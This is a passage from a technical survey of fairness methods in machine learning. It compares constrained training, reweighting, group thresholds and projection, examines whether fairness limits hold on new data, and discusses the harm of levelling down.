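On the tweets, constraints again did far better than projection, but so did every method that changes how much each example counts. The gap varied much more between runs under constraints than under reweighting (a standard deviation of 4.9 points against 0.9), so the small difference between their average gaps is probably due to chance. The fixed penalty's five-point advantage over constraints is probably real, since it is about three times its standard error.

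The failure to converge on the biographies is a more serious problem for constraints. Shen and colleagues suspect that the method is brittle when there are many classes. With 28 occupations and two genders, it has to control 56 TPRs, and some occupations are rare. Better damping might have helped, but an engineer with a similar task would probably have trouble getting it to converge too.

FairBatch did well on both tasks and resembles constrained training. It measures the TPR gap during training and draws more examples from the group with the lower TPR, so its sampling rates adapt much as multipliers do. With 1,000 tweets or fewer, however, it could not learn a usable model, while the penalty still worked.

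### Rebalancing as a fixed penalty

Rebalancing needs no fairness term in the loss. The engineer counts the examples in each combination of class and group, then reweights them or discards some from the larger combinations. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Balancing out Bias*, compared several ways of doing this. The table applies their formulas to the running example, where group A has 800 positives and 1,200 negatives, and group B has 200 and 800. The last two columns show their results on the biographies:

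| What has equal weight | Positive in A | Positive in B | Negative in A | Negative in B | Accuracy | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every example | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 82.3 | 16.0 |
| The two groups overall | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 82.3 | 15.6 |
| The two groups among positives | 0.625 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 | 79.4 | 9.7 |
| Every combination of class and group | 0.94 | 3.75 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 74.7 | 7.4 |

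The third row's method balances men and women within each of the 28 occupations. Balancing the groups overall hardly changed the gap, because the imbalance within each occupation remained. Giving every combination of gender and occupation the same weight produced the smallest gap, but it lowered accuracy by almost eight points because rare occupations had as much influence as common ones. Shen and colleagues' reweighting used these equal weights, which explains its low accuracy on the biographies.

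The weights in the third row, 0.625 and 2.5, are the same ones that the fixed penalty gives at λ = 0.10 and that constrained training gives at a multiplier of 0.125. In this example, balancing within the positives is therefore a penalty whose strength is set by counting examples instead of by tuning. This takes little work, but the counts may not give the right strength. If group B's cases are harder to recognise as well as rarer, equal weight will leave a gap, while the multiplier in constrained training would keep rising.

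The tweet experiment suits rebalancing unusually well because the link between dialect and sentiment exists only in the training data. Weights of 0.625 and 2.5 remove the link exactly, which is possible in few real problems.

Han and colleagues also tested Gate, the method that feeds group membership to the classifier, with and without rebalanced training data. On the tweets, Gate alone more than doubled the gap, from 31.0 to 65.2 points. Rebalancing alone reduced the gap to 21.5, and the two together reduced it to 13.8. Knowing the group therefore helped only after rebalancing had removed the benefit of using it as a shortcut.

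### Why the best fair classifier is often a threshold shift

An even simpler alternative, which Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016, doesn't change training but gives each group its own decision threshold. It needs only each person's score and group, plus labelled data to choose the thresholds, so it works on models that can't be retrained.

Adjusting a trained classifier's decisions works much better with scores than with yes-or-no answers. To raise group B's TPR from 0.70 to 0.90 without scores, an engineer would have to accept a random two-thirds of B's rejected members. If the classifier had rejected 720 of B's 800 negatives, this would add 480 false alarms. With scores, the engineer can first accept the rejected members who are most likely to be positives.

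A short calculation shows why thresholds can be as good as constraints. Suppose a person has probability p of being positive, and a missed positive in their group has weight w. Predicting negative has an expected cost of w × p, and predicting positive has an expected cost of 1 − p. Predicting positive is therefore better when

p > 1 / (1 + w)

Constrained training changes w, so its effect on the best decision is to move the threshold:

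| Multiplier λ_B | Weight in A | Threshold in A | Weight in B | Threshold in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.055 | 0.835 | 0.545 | 1.66 | 0.376 |
| 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.615 | 2.5 | 0.286 |

If an ordinary model already gives the right probabilities, applying these thresholds to it produces the same decisions as the best constrained model. Hardt and colleagues prove more generally that if a score is Bayes optimal, meaning it is the true probability given everything the model can observe, then correcting it after training gives the best possible fair classifier.

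When the person's group is unknown at the time of the decision, the best rule uses the probability of each group instead. With the last row's weights, the classifier should predict a positive when

2.5 × P(positive and in B) + 0.625 × P(positive and in A) > P(negative)

For example, a person may have a 40% chance of being positive. If the 40% divides equally between the groups, the left side is 0.625, which exceeds 0.6, so the answer is yes. If 30 of the 40 percentage points belong to group A, the left side is 0.44 and the answer is no. Yang, Huang and Chang (2025) prove in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* that the best classifier has this form for several fairness criteria and any number of groups.

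Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, turn the rule into an algorithm. They train an ordinary model to predict the label and the group together, then find the weights with a linear program. Errors in the group estimates carry over into the TPRs, so a limit that holds for the estimated groups may fail for the real ones. Xian and Zhao show that calibrated estimates, whose stated probabilities match actual frequencies, reduce this problem.

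### Thresholds against 11,000 models

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested thresholds on a far larger scale than anyone had tested constraints on text. Their main data came from five US census tasks, such as predicting income or health insurance, with 0.6 to 2.3 million people each. They limited differences in both true and false positive rates among four racial groups. For each task they trained 1,000 models, using 50 random settings for each of 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method. Three of the fairness methods constrain training, including the two reductions by Agarwal and colleagues.

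Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to thresholds in two ways. First, researchers usually set thresholds for exactly equal rates but allowed rival methods a small gap, which is easier to achieve. Cruz and Hardt therefore wrote a linear program that finds the best thresholds for any allowed gap. Second, rival methods often started from a better underlying model, so their advantage might have had nothing to do with fairness.

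Cruz and Hardt separate the two effects by "unprocessing" each constrained model, which means choosing the group thresholds that maximize its accuracy, ignoring fairness. The resulting accuracy shows how good the model's scores are. They then take the most accurate unprocessed model and set its thresholds for each tolerance.

On all five tasks, this model matched or beat the other 999 at every level of fairness, within the margin of error. Extra tests with two racial groups and on a medical survey gave the same result. Among the methods that act during training, one reduction and a constrained form of gradient boosting did best, but the reduction took about ten times as long to train as ordinary boosting.

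On three of the five tasks, the most accurate scores came from a model trained with a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt suggest that the extra computation these methods use may have improved the scores. An engineer could therefore train with constraints and still set the final trade-off with thresholds.

This is the strongest evidence against constrained training for tabular data. It does not show which method keeps more accuracy on text and images, which Cruz and Hardt left out. Their explanation is that boosted trees on large tables come close to the true probabilities, which a network trained on 23,000 tweets may not do.

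### When constraints during training can still win

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, constructed cases in which thresholds fail badly. Half the population is positive. Group membership matches the true label 95% of the time, and one other input, a test result, matches it 90% of the time. The two make their errors independently. The true probabilities are then:

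| Group | Test result | Probability of being positive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positive | 99.4% |
| 1 | Negative | 67.9% |
| 0 | Positive | 32.1% |
| 0 | Negative | 0.6% |

The most accurate classifier accepts everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0, with an error rate of 5%. Its yes-or-no answers depend only on the group, so an engineer who has just those answers can equalise the TPRs only by treating everyone alike, which gives an error rate of 50%. A classifier trained with a constraint would use the test result instead, with equal rates in both groups and an error rate of 10%.

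Thresholds solve the problem when applied to the full probabilities. A threshold of 80% in group 1 and 20% in group 0 accepts exactly the people with a positive test result. So the failure comes from information that the first model discarded.

Woodworth and colleagues' second example shows that this can happen even to a model trained to output probabilities. If a strict limit on the size of its weights means a linear model can use only one of the two inputs, it uses the group, because that is slightly more informative. Its scores then don't use the test result, and no threshold can recover it. A constraint has to act during training, while the weights on the inputs are still being set, so constraints are most promising for small or heavily regularised models.

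The practical evidence for this is thin. Yang, Huang and Chang turned their optimal rule into two algorithms, one that reweights examples during training and one that adjusts outputs afterwards. The training version often had the better trade-off, especially on COMPAS, a reoffending dataset of only about 5,000 people. That fits the theory, since probabilities are harder to estimate from little data. But Cruz and Hardt avoided COMPAS because of serious problems with how it was collected.

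Xian and Zhao's results are more mixed. Methods that act during training sometimes had higher accuracy at moderate gaps, but in most cases they could not reach gaps as small as output adjustment could. This was also true when Xian and Zhao fine-tuned BERT on 393,423 biographies, one of the few tests without a frozen encoder. But the only training-time method in that test was adversarial training, because their version of the reductions handles only two classes.

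### How the selection rule changes the winner

Each method produces a whole frontier of models, so a comparison also depends on how the researcher picks one model from each. One rule is the performance budget described earlier, which amounts to a floor on accuracy. Applying different budgets to Shen and colleagues' biography results gives a different winner each time:

| Largest accepted loss of accuracy | Winner | Accuracy | TPR gap |
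|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | FairBatch | 81.8 | 10.8 |
| 3 points | Penalty that only raises weights | 80.0 | 9.0 |
| 7 points | Reweighting | 76.2 | 8.6 |

Which method does better also depends on the performance measure. Downsampling beats reweighting by 2.3 points on accuracy, but reweighting is ahead by 1.5 points on macro F1, which counts rare and common occupations equally.

Another rule picks the model with the shortest distance to an ideal point, such as perfect accuracy with no gap. If a model has 80% accuracy and a gap of 9 points, the distance is √(20² + 9²), or about 22. The distance gives every model a single number, but it weights a point of accuracy the same as a point of gap, which a hospital may not accept. The choice of ideal point can also change the ranking.

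Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023), in *Fair Enough*, showed how much these rules matter. They compared INLP with three forms of adversarial training (ADV, DADV and A-ADV) on the biographies, this time with four groups defined by gender and economic status. They selected models on validation data with seven different rules, then measured each model's distance to the ideal point on test data. Five of the rules are shown here, with the area under the frontier in the last row:

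| Selection rule | INLP | ADV | DADV | A-ADV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | **41.9** | 44.6 | 44.7 | 45.4 |
| Highest fairness | 70.2 | 49.4 | **39.9** | 62.1 |
| Fairest within 5 points of accuracy | 41.9 | 41.2 | **40.4** | 43.8 |
| Fairest within 10 points of accuracy | 41.9 | **41.2** | 41.9 | 42.8 |
| Shortest distance | 41.9 | 39.0 | 37.9 | **36.9** |
| Area under the frontier (higher is better) | 39.8 | 43.6 | **44.5** | 44.0 |

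Every method performs best under at least one rule. INLP does so only when the rule ignores fairness. It performs worst when the rule ignores accuracy, in which case extra rounds of projection can make the classifier useless.

Han and colleagues recommend comparing the area under the whole frontier, because this avoids picking a single model. This suits a general comparison of methods, but it includes parts of the frontier that a given user would never choose. They therefore also define a partial area, which covers only acceptable levels of accuracy or fairness. An organisation with a fixed limit on the gap can use a simpler rule and choose the most accurate model that meets the limit.

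### Unequal tuning and newer models

Results for the same method also vary widely between papers. Three papers by overlapping teams applied INLP to the same tweet task. The TPR gap rose from 31.0 to 33.8 points in *Balancing out Bias*, but fell from 40.2 to 36.8 in Shen and colleagues' penalty paper and from 38.8 to 14.4 in their study of leakage. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that later work got better results from both INLP and adversarial training with more tuning. Projection's poor results on the tweets are therefore weak evidence against it, and comparing figures across papers is unreliable.

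The evidence is also limited because the encoders were frozen. Shen and colleagues note that fine-tuning the encoder might remove more bias, which could change the ranking. Fine-tuning could help constrained training more than projection, because the constraints could then change the whole network, but it could also worsen the instability that constrained training showed on the biographies.

*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) compared prompting a language model to reduce bias, using only a few training examples, with conventional methods that learn from the full Adult dataset. The conventional methods did better, even against four stronger language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Using a newer and larger model on tabular data therefore does not remove the need for a fairness method.

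*Simulating a Bias Mitigation Scenario in Large Language Models* (2025) compared three simple methods on predicting professions. Adjusting the outputs towards equalised odds reduced a measure of unequal prediction rates the most, from 0.90 to 0.40, while accuracy fell from 94.0% to 93.3%. Oversampling reduced the measure to 0.45 with 93.5% accuracy, and loss weighting reduced it to 0.55 with 93.7%. The methods with smaller gaps were slightly less accurate, as expected on a trade-off frontier, so none of the three is clearly better.

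Retraining a language model to reduce bias can also make it less fair. *Improving Fairness in LLMs Through Testing-Time Adversaries* (2025) tested one such fine-tuning method and found that it worsened fairness measures by up to 17 percentage points on average. A fair test of constrained training would fine-tune one current model separately with constraints, a penalty and rebalanced data, give each method the same tuning budget, and compare the results with projection and group thresholds applied to the original model.

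## Does a constraint met in training hold on new data?

A hospital that limits its gap in true positive rate (TPR) to five percentage points wants the limit to hold for next year's patients, but training can only check it on past ones. In the Adult experiment, the shrunk proxy version met its limit exactly in training but narrowly missed it on new data. This happens because rates measured on few people are noisy and because the model adapts to the particular people in its sample.

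### Sampling error in small groups

Suppose a trained classifier has a true TPR of 0.70 in group B, meaning it would find 70% of the group's positives over the long run. In a sample of n positives, the measured rate varies around 0.70 with a standard error of √(0.70 × 0.30 / n). The standard error is about 0.03 with 200 positives and about 0.10 with 20, which is twice the tolerance of 0.05.

Now suppose group A also has a true TPR of 0.70, so there is no gap, and contributes 800 positives. The classifier would still appear to break the 0.05 limit about 8% of the time with 200 positives in group B, and about 60% of the time with 20. A margin of error of five points takes about 320 positives, and halving it takes four times as many.

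When a limit on a group's performance gap reduces accuracy, constrained training tends to leave the group exactly at the limit. On new data, the group is then about as likely to exceed the limit as to stay under it. If ten groups are at their limits and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten pass is about one in a thousand. An engineer who needs to pass an audit should therefore train to a tighter limit than the audit uses.

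### How the model adapts to its sample

These figures assume that someone checks a finished model once. Training searches for a model that does well on the sample, so it also favours models that do well there by chance. If 100 candidate models all have a true TPR of 0.70 in group B and make independent errors on the 200 positives, the highest measured TPR will be about 0.78 on average, because the largest overestimate among 100 is typically 2.5 standard errors. Training a neural network effectively selects from far more than 100 candidates.

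In the extreme case, the network memorises the training data, so its TPR is 1 in every group, every deviation is zero, and the multipliers stay at zero. The constraint then has no effect on the model, however much the groups' TPRs differ on new data.

### One sample for the model, another for the multipliers

Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, proposed splitting the training data in two. The model learns from the first part, while violations on the second determine how the multipliers change. Memorising the first part doesn't help the model meet its limits on the second, so the multipliers keep rising until the gaps on the second part close. Woodworth and colleagues had earlier used a second sample only to fit a simple correction for equalised odds after training.

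The guarantee rests on how little the second sample can influence the model:

1. The second sample affects the model only through the weights on the loss and the constraints. With m constraints, that is m + 1 numbers, even if the model has millions of parameters.
2. If the algorithm rounds these weights to a fine grid, each grid point leads to one model, which depends only on the first sample. The list of possible models is therefore fixed before anyone looks at the second sample.
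3. For a fixed list, the largest sampling error grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.

With probability 1 − δ, each violation measured on the second sample is then within this distance of the true one:

R × √[(m ln(10B/ε) + ln(2m/δ)) / 2n]

Here n is the size of the second sample, R is the range of values one example can contribute to a constraint, B is the largest possible loss, and ε is the precision of the optimisation. The size of the model does not appear, which is the main advantage over training on one sample.

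The bound is still very loose for small groups. In the running example, only one person in 15 is a positive from group B, so R is 15. With one constraint, 1,500 people in the second sample, B = 15 and ε = δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.94, which guarantees almost nothing. Reducing it to 0.05 would require about half a million people in the second sample. The proofs also assume either an idealised optimiser or strongly convex losses, so the method is a heuristic for neural networks.

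Cotter and colleagues tested it on four real datasets, averaging over 100 random splits. The one-sample version used all the training data for both the model and the multipliers. Each cell gives the error rate and the largest violation on test data, and a negative violation means slack:

| Dataset | Constraints on | No constraints | One sample | Two samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | False positive rates of 8 groups | 14.2%, 0.300 | 17.3%, 0.022 | 19.9%, −0.008 |
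| Business listings | TPRs and accuracy, 19 limits | 15.6%, 0.278 | 22.2%, 0.073 | 22.1%, 0.072 |
| Adult | Positive prediction rates of 4 groups | 15.6%, 0.075 | 15.6%, 0.011 | 16.9%, 0.005 |
| COMPAS | TPRs of 4 groups | 35.3%, 0.046 | 35.3%, 0.038 | 37.8%, 0.004 |

COMPAS, the reoffending dataset, shows something close to the memorisation problem. The unconstrained network had an error rate of 21.6% on training data and 35.3% on test data, and its largest training violation was 0.004. The constraint therefore had almost nothing to correct in training, and it barely reduced the violation on test data. When the multipliers were set on a separate sample, the test violation fell to 0.004.

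The method did not help with the business listings, where the model already broke the limits on the data used to set the multipliers. On the other three datasets it raised the error rate by 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, partly because the model was trained on half as many examples. Both versions used the same limits, so the experiment does not show whether training on all the data with a tighter limit would work as well and raise the error rate less.

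### What constrained-learning theory guarantees

A class of models is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learnable if, with enough examples, training is very likely to find a model whose loss is within ε of the best in the class. Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, added a second condition, that the model also meets every constraint on average to within ε on new data. They proved that any class that is learnable without constraints is also learnable with them. The number of examples needed is

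N = C × (d + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

where δ is the accepted chance of failure, d measures the flexibility of the class and C is an unspecified constant. For a linear classifier, d is the number of weights.

Training needs this many examples from each distribution in the problem. For a limit on group B's TPR, that distribution is the group's actual positives, so the sample size is 200, not 3,000. With ten weights, ε = δ = 0.05 and C set to 1, the formula requires about 5,200 positives per group, while checking one finished model requires about 320. For a large network, d is so large that the formula gives no useful number.

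That result assumes someone can solve the constrained problem on the sample, which is hard for a neural network. Chamon and Ribeiro therefore also analysed the multiplier method, under four assumptions:

- The losses are bounded, change smoothly and are convex in the model's outputs. This excludes a TPR computed from yes-or-no decisions.
- The network can approximate every function in a richer, convex class to within a small error ν.
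- Some model meets the limits with room to spare.
- For any multipliers, the optimiser comes close to the lowest possible value of the Lagrangian.

Under these assumptions, a network that is not flexible enough is less accurate but still meets the limits. The extra loss is at most (1 + the sum of the multipliers) × Mν, where M is how fast the losses change with the outputs.

Their own test on Adult used a different kind of constraint, which required a prediction to stay the same when the person's recorded gender was switched. Switching gender changed about 8% of an unconstrained network's test predictions, but less than 1% of the constrained network's. Every person in the data provides direct evidence about this constraint, so it is much easier to learn than a limit on a small group's TPR.

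Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021) extends the theory to non-convex losses. *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (2024) proves that the multiplier method can nearly meet the limits without a random mixture of models if the model is flexible enough. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) still uses the same two-part definition of success.

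Barthakur and Chamon (2025) covered exact equality between groups in *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints*. Exact equality needs stronger assumptions, because the problem must stay solvable when the targets shift slightly in any direction. Their bound on the error in the estimated best loss multiplies the sampling error by one plus the sum of the multipliers. Estimates from a sample are therefore least reliable for the limits that reduce accuracy the most. On COMPAS, they found that requiring exactly equal rates of positive predictions gave about the same disparity as a tolerance of 0.0001, and a smaller one than a tolerance of 0.01. They see this as a reason not to use a tolerance. But a test set of around 2,000 people cannot confirm that a gap is as small as 0.0001, so a hospital would still need to decide how large a measured gap it accepts.

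### A hundred constraints on pruned networks

Pruning removes most of a network's weights so that it can run on a small device such as a phone. It can harm some groups much more than others. In *Balancing Act*, Hashemizadeh, Farnadi and colleagues (2023) limited this harm by capping each group's drop in accuracy at the drop for the whole dataset plus a tolerance. They trained the networks with proxy constraints.

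Small groups made the measured violations noisy. With 100 groups of equal size, a batch of 128 images has about one image per group. The researchers therefore kept a replay buffer, a record of whether the model was right on each group's most recent examples, and computed the violations from it. A longer buffer gives steadier estimates, but more of its entries come from older versions of the model.

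The table shows the excess loss of accuracy in the worst-affected group, in percentage points. Ordinary fine-tuning retrains the pruned network without constraints:

| Dataset and groups | Weights removed | Tolerance | Ordinary: training | Ordinary: test | Constrained: training | Constrained: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace, by race | 99% | 2 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| UTKFace, by race and gender | 90% | 3 | 10.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
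| UTKFace, by race and gender | 92.5% | 3 | 30.7 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-100, by image class | 92.5% | 2 | 3.0 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 13.8 |

The constrained networks met every limit in training. On the more heavily pruned UTKFace network, constraints reduced the excess loss from 30.7 points to 2.3 in training, but only from 3.6 to 3.3 on test data. On CIFAR-100, the excess loss on test data was almost seven times the tolerance. Hashemizadeh and colleagues conclude that no method they tried reliably reduced the disparities on unseen data.

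Memorisation probably explains part of the CIFAR-100 result, since accuracy was 99.6% in training and 64.8% on test data. Noise may explain much of the rest, because the test set has only 100 images per class. If pruning changes whether the network is right on 20 of them, the measured change has a standard error of about 4.5 points, and the largest such error across the 100 classes would average about 11 points. The result shows that this test set is too small to verify a two-point limit, but it is weaker evidence that the true disparities are close to 14 points.

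### Too many groups for separate multipliers

A group with very few examples provides little data for setting its multiplier. *Approximate Heavily-Constrained Learning with Lagrange Multiplier Models* (Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues, 2020) replaces the list of multipliers with a model that predicts each group's multiplier from the group's characteristics. Ten two-valued attributes produce 1,024 full intersections, but a linear multiplier model needs only 20 numbers, one for each attribute value, and adds up the ten that apply to a group. Data from larger groups can therefore help set the multipliers for small intersections that share their attribute values.

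However, a simple multiplier model enforces only combinations of the limits. For example, if two groups share one multiplier, training enforces the average of their two constraints. If their violations are 0.06 and −0.08, the average is −0.01, so the multiplier falls even though the first group is over its limit. Narasimhan and colleagues regard this as failing gracefully when no model can satisfy every constraint. A more flexible multiplier model can enforce more limits individually.

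They also prove a bound on how well the constraints generalise, which depends on the complexity of the multiplier model, not on the number of constraints. The bound applies to a summary of the violations, which for a very simple multiplier model may be just their average. The engineer therefore has to choose between enforcing broad averages that are likely to hold on new data and narrow limits that may fit noise.

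### Noisy group labels

Sometimes the recorded group is a guess, as when a lender infers race from a postcode. Suppose 20% of the positives recorded in each group belong to the other, and these mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's predictions. Every measured TPR gap is then 60% of the true one. True rates of 0.90 and 0.70 would be measured as 0.86 and 0.74, and a measured gap of 5 points would correspond to a true gap of more than 8.

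If mistakes in the group labels are related to the predictions, a simple correction no longer works. Suppose the classifier finds 170 of the 200 positives recorded in group B, a TPR of 0.85, and a survey shows that 20 of the 200 don't belong to the group. The TPR for the other 180 is 150/180, or 0.83, if the classifier found all 20, and 170/180, or 0.94, if it missed all 20.

One remedy is to require that the limit hold for every assignment of true groups consistent with what is known about errors in the recorded groups. Narasimhan and colleagues treat each such assignment as a separate constraint. This creates an enormous number of constraints, so a multiplier model is a natural choice. The protection still depends on good estimates of how the recorded groups relate to the true ones, and covering unlikely assignments may reduce accuracy.

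### When the population changes

The guarantees so far assume that new data come from the same distribution as the training data. Even a mild change in distribution can break a performance-deviation constraint. In the running example, a tolerance of 0.05 allows a gap of up to 0.0625 between the two groups' TPRs, such as 0.90 and 0.8375. If group B's share of all positives then falls from 20% to 10%, its deviation from the overall rate rises from 0.05 to 0.056, which exceeds the tolerance even though the classifier and both groups' TPRs are unchanged. A limit of 0.0625 on the gap between the two groups would still hold.

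A change in the patient population is more serious. If a hospital starts seeing milder cases in one group, that group's TPR may fall, and the old sample can't show the drop. *Model-Based Domain Generalization* (2021) builds on Chamon and Ribeiro's theory to derive guarantees for models used in new settings. But the definition of learnability it borrows requires samples from every distribution, so by itself it gives no guarantee for a population without data. The practical safeguard is to check each group's TPR regularly on recent patients.

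### Enforcing a limit at prediction time

*Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (ICML 2026) enforces limits on the predictions themselves, to avoid relying on the training sample. It adds a fairness layer to the end of a network. The layer takes the scores for a batch of people and returns the closest set of scores whose group averages differ by no more than the tolerance.

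Suppose a batch has twice as many people from group A as from group B, with average scores of 0.60 and 0.40, and the tolerance is 0.02. The gap of 0.20 has to shrink by 0.18. The smallest overall change lowers every score in group A by 0.06 and raises every score in group B by 0.12. The layer is also active during training, so the rest of the network can adapt to it.

This does not work when people arrive one at a time, because a single person has no group gap. For small batches, the researchers therefore maintain a multiplier while the model is in use, updating it by the usual rule after each batch. They keep each batch's scores close to the originals while adding a penalty equal to the multiplier times the batch size times the gap. They prove that the average gap over all batches, weighted by batch size, eventually falls to the tolerance or below if compliant predictions exist for each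 batch.

The guarantee has important limits:

- It describes the long run, so early batches can break the limit.
- It concerns average scores and not decisions. If half of group A scores 0.9 and half 0.2, while everyone in group B scores 0.55, the averages are equal. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier accepts half of group A and all of group B.
- A person's score can depend on who else is in the batch.
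- The layer needs to know which cases are actually positive to equalise TPRs, and nobody knows that when the model makes its predictions. In use, it can therefore enforce a version of demographic parity but not equal opportunity.

In the experiments, a network trained with the layer was usually more accurate than one that applied the same correction only after training. With the Swin-T image model, accuracy at detecting smiles was 91.8% with the layer and 88.8% with the later correction. The layer had the lowest test loss on 22 to 27 of the 32 synthetic datasets, depending on the batch sizes. The experiments included comparisons with fixed penalties but not with learned multipliers, so they do not show whether the layer improves on constrained training.

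### Do penalties or representation debiasing generalise better?

In the same synthetic experiments, the penalised models still broke the limit in 11 cases with large batches, even though the researchers chose each penalty weight on validation data. In seven of these cases, the gap was about seven times the target or more. On the census benchmark's test data, a penalised model also broke a limit that the constrained models met.

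*Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Laakom, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured the gender gap in predictions on COMPAS training and test data, using ordinary training and three fairness penalties. All four methods had larger gaps on test data, especially when the training set was small. With some penalties, the gap grew slightly less than with ordinary training, but with others it grew up to twice as much.

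Their theory links the increase to group size. For equalised odds, replacing one example can change the measured unfairness by at most 2/(s + 2), where s is the size of the smallest combination of group and true label. In the running example, the smallest combination is group B's 200 positives, so the maximum change is about 0.01. With 20 positives, it would be about 0.09.

The theory suggested a remedy, drawing half of every batch from each group. With 2,500 training examples, this reduced the test gap between men and women from 0.026 to 0.003 for one penalty, but only from 0.136 to 0.126 for another. Laakom and colleagues attribute the reductions to better generalisation, but balanced batches may have reduced the gap in training too.

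Ramirez and colleagues concede that few methods address this problem directly. Representation debiasing may have an advantage because it usually fits only a small final layer, which has less room to adapt to the sample than a whole network does. But the method also has to estimate which directions to remove, and even LEACE hid the group slightly less well on new images than on those used to fit it.

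A fair test would need a dataset large enough to set aside 10,000 positives per group, which brings the standard error of a TPR of 0.70 below half a percentage point. Researchers would then train each method on random samples with 50, 200, 800 and 3,200 positives in the smallest group. The methods would include constraints with one and two samples, constraints with a tighter limit, a penalty, representation debiasing and separate thresholds for each group. Every method would have to reach the same deviation in training, and the main result would be how much that deviation grows on the large test set at equal accuracy. Repeating the test with frozen and fully trained encoders would show how much of the growth comes from the model's flexibility. A second test set from a later year or another hospital would show which limits still hold when the population changes.

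## What closing a gap costs, and who pays

A limit on deviation does not specify which group has to change. In the running example, the true positive rate (TPR) is 0.90 in group A and 0.70 in group B, and a tolerance of 0.05 allows a gap of 0.0625 between them. A classifier can comply by finding more of B's positives or by missing more of A's:

| | Found in A (of 800) | Found in B (of 200) | TPR in A | TPR in B | Overall TPR | B's shortfall |
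|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 720 | 140 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Lower A | 610 | 140 | 0.7625 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Raise B | 720 | 168 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.888 | 0.048 |

Lowering group A's true positive rate (TPR) loses 110 correct detections and doesn't help group B. Raising group B's TPR adds 28 correct detections. Both changes satisfy the constraint, so the choice between them depends on the rest of the objective, which is usually accuracy.

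### Why accuracy can favour the worse option

Changing the decisions the classifier is least sure about adds the fewest errors. Suppose the next people in line to be flagged in group B each have a one-in-three chance of being positive, while the least certain of those already flagged in group A each have a chance of 8 in 15. Finding 28 more positives in B then means flagging 84 more people, 56 of them false alarms, so total errors rise by 28. Missing 110 more positives in A means no longer flagging 206 people, which avoids 96 false alarms, so total errors rise by only 14. Missing more positives in A is therefore the more accurate option, even though it helps nobody.

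Real borderline cases vary, and each further change reduces accuracy more than the last, so the most accurate way to close the gap usually makes performance worse for group A and better for group B. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, cite a 2017 proof of this for classifiers with well-calibrated scores. They object to the part of A's loss that B's gain does not require, since missing a patient in group A does not help a doctor find one in group B.

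Part of the problem is a loss that counts every error equally. If a missed cancer does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, flagging the 84 people in B is a clear improvement, and no longer flagging the 206 in A is harmful. An engineer should weight errors in the loss by realistic estimates of their harm before adding any constraint. This increases the penalty for levelling down but does not rule it out, because every threshold has borderline cases.

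### Image classifiers that got worse for everyone

The strongest evidence of harm comes from computer vision. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) tested existing fairness methods on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, with men and women as the groups. The methods included oversampling, adversarial training, fixed penalties and synthetic training images. Averaged over 13 attributes, all of these methods lowered accuracy in both the worse-served and the better-served group. All but one also lowered the TPR, even though a smaller TPR gap was one of the measures of success.

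Zietlow and colleagues base their explanation on the memorisation problem described earlier, which leaves almost no training gap to correct. The gap on new images comes from differences in how well the network generalises to each group. Damaging the network can shrink that gap, since a classifier that guesses at random has equal error rates in every group. Zietlow and colleagues suspect that some methods work this way, for instance by adding noise to training. They did not test learned multipliers.

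### The moral and legal argument

Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the Fairlearn library's introductory example on the Adult census data, using the reduction method of Agarwal and colleagues. They limited gaps in positive predictions, true negative rates and true positive rates in turn. Each time, the worse-served group's rate rose and the better-served group's fell. Reweighting with the AI Fairness 360 toolkit had the same effect on credit data. These results are milder than those on CelebA because the disadvantaged group gained. They show that the toolkits lower the better-served group's rate, but not how much of that loss was avoidable.

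Fairness reports usually give only the gap, which hides such losses. The tables that compared constraints with projection and rebalancing have the same weakness.

Mittelstadt and colleagues draw on court cases to argue that equal treatment can leave the people who complained no better off. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all, and the US Supreme Court allowed the closure in 1971. In another case, a pregnant student sued a school district that had refused her entry to an honour society. She won, and the district withdrew from the society altogether. The city and the district each made treatment equal in a way that expressed contempt for the people the remedy was meant to help.

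Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down is sometimes justified, but conclude that it rarely is in machine learning. It can be a temporary step towards extending a benefit to everyone. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the courts considered same-sex marriage, and a developer could similarly hold back a model's performance for its most profitable customers until it works for everyone. Levelling down can also be justified when a good is scarce and one group's share has to shrink for another's to grow, but correct diagnoses are not scarce in this way.

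The argument about scarcity depends on how the prediction is used. If a hospital can scan only a fixed number of people, each extra scan for group B means one fewer for group A. Some of A's loss then makes B's gain possible, and the objection no longer applies to that part.

### Later evidence

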